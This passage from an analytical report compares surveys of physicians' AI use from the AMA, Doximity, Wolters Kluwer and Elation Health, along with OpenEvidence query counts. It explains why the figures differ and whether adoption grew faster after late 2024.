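|---|---|
| Leaving out the AMA's uncertain responses (81% to 72%) | 9 points |
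| Moving from the AMA's named use to Doximity's current use (72% to 63%) | 9 points |
| Requiring weekly use (63% to 62%) | 1 point |
| Requiring daily use (62% to 47%) | 15 points |

Differences in what the surveys count as use therefore account for 25 of the 34 points. The other 9 points are the gap between the results of two fairly similar questions. Sampling error can't explain that gap, because its margin of error is between 3 and 4 points.

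Wording may explain some of the remaining gap. The AMA showed physicians a list of 17 tasks, which could remind them of a translation tool or billing feature they would otherwise have forgotten. Doximity asked about AI in clinical practice, so some doctors may not have counted administrative tools. Missing answers to the AMA's adoption question could also contribute to the gap. If 29% of the 350 physicians who didn't answer it had named a use, the AMA's figure would fall to 63%, the same as Doximity's.

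The Wolters Kluwer results are harder to reconcile with Doximity's. In 2025, 38% of doctors in the Wolters Kluwer survey used generative AI at least weekly and 43% never did. The remaining 19%, a third of all users, used it less often. In Doximity's winter survey, only 2% of AI users used it less than weekly. Occasional users could explain why the 91% for 2026 is so far above the AMA's 72%, but it isn't clear why Doximity found so few of them. Doctors who use an AI tool once a month may not think of themselves as "currently using" AI.

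Specialty also explains only part of the difference in daily use between Elation Health and Doximity. Across Doximity's two earlier survey periods, daily use was about 14 percentage points higher among family physicians than among all physicians. If Doximity's overall figure is just above 50%, adding 14 points gives about 65%, still roughly 10 points below Elation's 75%. The exact Doximity figure could be higher, and practices that buy records software with built-in AI may also use AI more than others.

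Reporting errors can widen the gap between figures more than any of these differences. In Doximity's March 2026 report, 74% of the physicians who use AI used it daily, which was about 47% of all respondents. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* cites that report but states that 74% of physicians now use AI daily.

### Whether use grew faster before or after late 2024

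The outside evidence favors faster growth after late 2024. Doximity's overall rate rose from 47% to 63% in about eight and a half months, or roughly 1.9 percentage points a month. That is close to the growth in the AMA's named use between its last two surveys (about 1.7 points a month) and well above the growth in its headline figure (about 1.1).

The 2025 levels in other surveys also fit the AMA's figure for named use better than its 66% headline figure. Doximity's 47% in spring 2025 is almost the same as the AMA's 48% from the previous November and far below 66%. Wolters Kluwer's 2025 survey found that 57% had used generative AI for work, also below 66%, although its question covered fewer kinds of AI. If two-thirds of physicians had knowingly used AI by late 2024, both surveys should probably have found more users.

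OpenEvidence's records show when use of that tool took off. The company's monthly count of questions, roughly 15 million in September 2025, had reached nearly 27 million by April 2026, according to Boing Boing. Assuming steady percentage growth between the company's published counts since July 2024 and continuing the last rate to June 2026, the months add up to about 270 million questions. This is very close to the 271 million in the *JAMA* study, so the company's counts of questions look more reliable than its claims about daily users. (The early counts covered only physicians, so the match may be partly luck.)

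By the same estimate, clinicians asked about 1 million questions in November 2024 and 21 million in January 2026. Fewer than 2% of the questions in the study came before December 2024.

This supports the AMA's finding that the use of AI for research summaries rose sharply between its last two surveys. It is weaker evidence about AI use as a whole, because a new product starts with almost no users and some of its users had probably switched from ChatGPT. ZoomRx's *How medical AI has fundamentally changed how physicians research* found a similar shift among cancer and blood specialists. Among the sources they used for research, OpenEvidence rose from 15th by time spent in early 2025 to second a year later. This shows that it quickly displaced other sources, but some of those sources may also have used AI.

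The main weakness of the outside evidence is that little of it covers the period from 2023 through most of 2024. Doximity's series begins in spring 2025, so it can't show how fast use grew before then. The surveys also can't rule out an early surge in AI that physicians didn't notice, since a doctor unaware of an AI feature would be unlikely to report it to either the AMA or Doximity. Employers could help settle this by publishing when they turned on AI features in their records systems and how many doctors used them each month.
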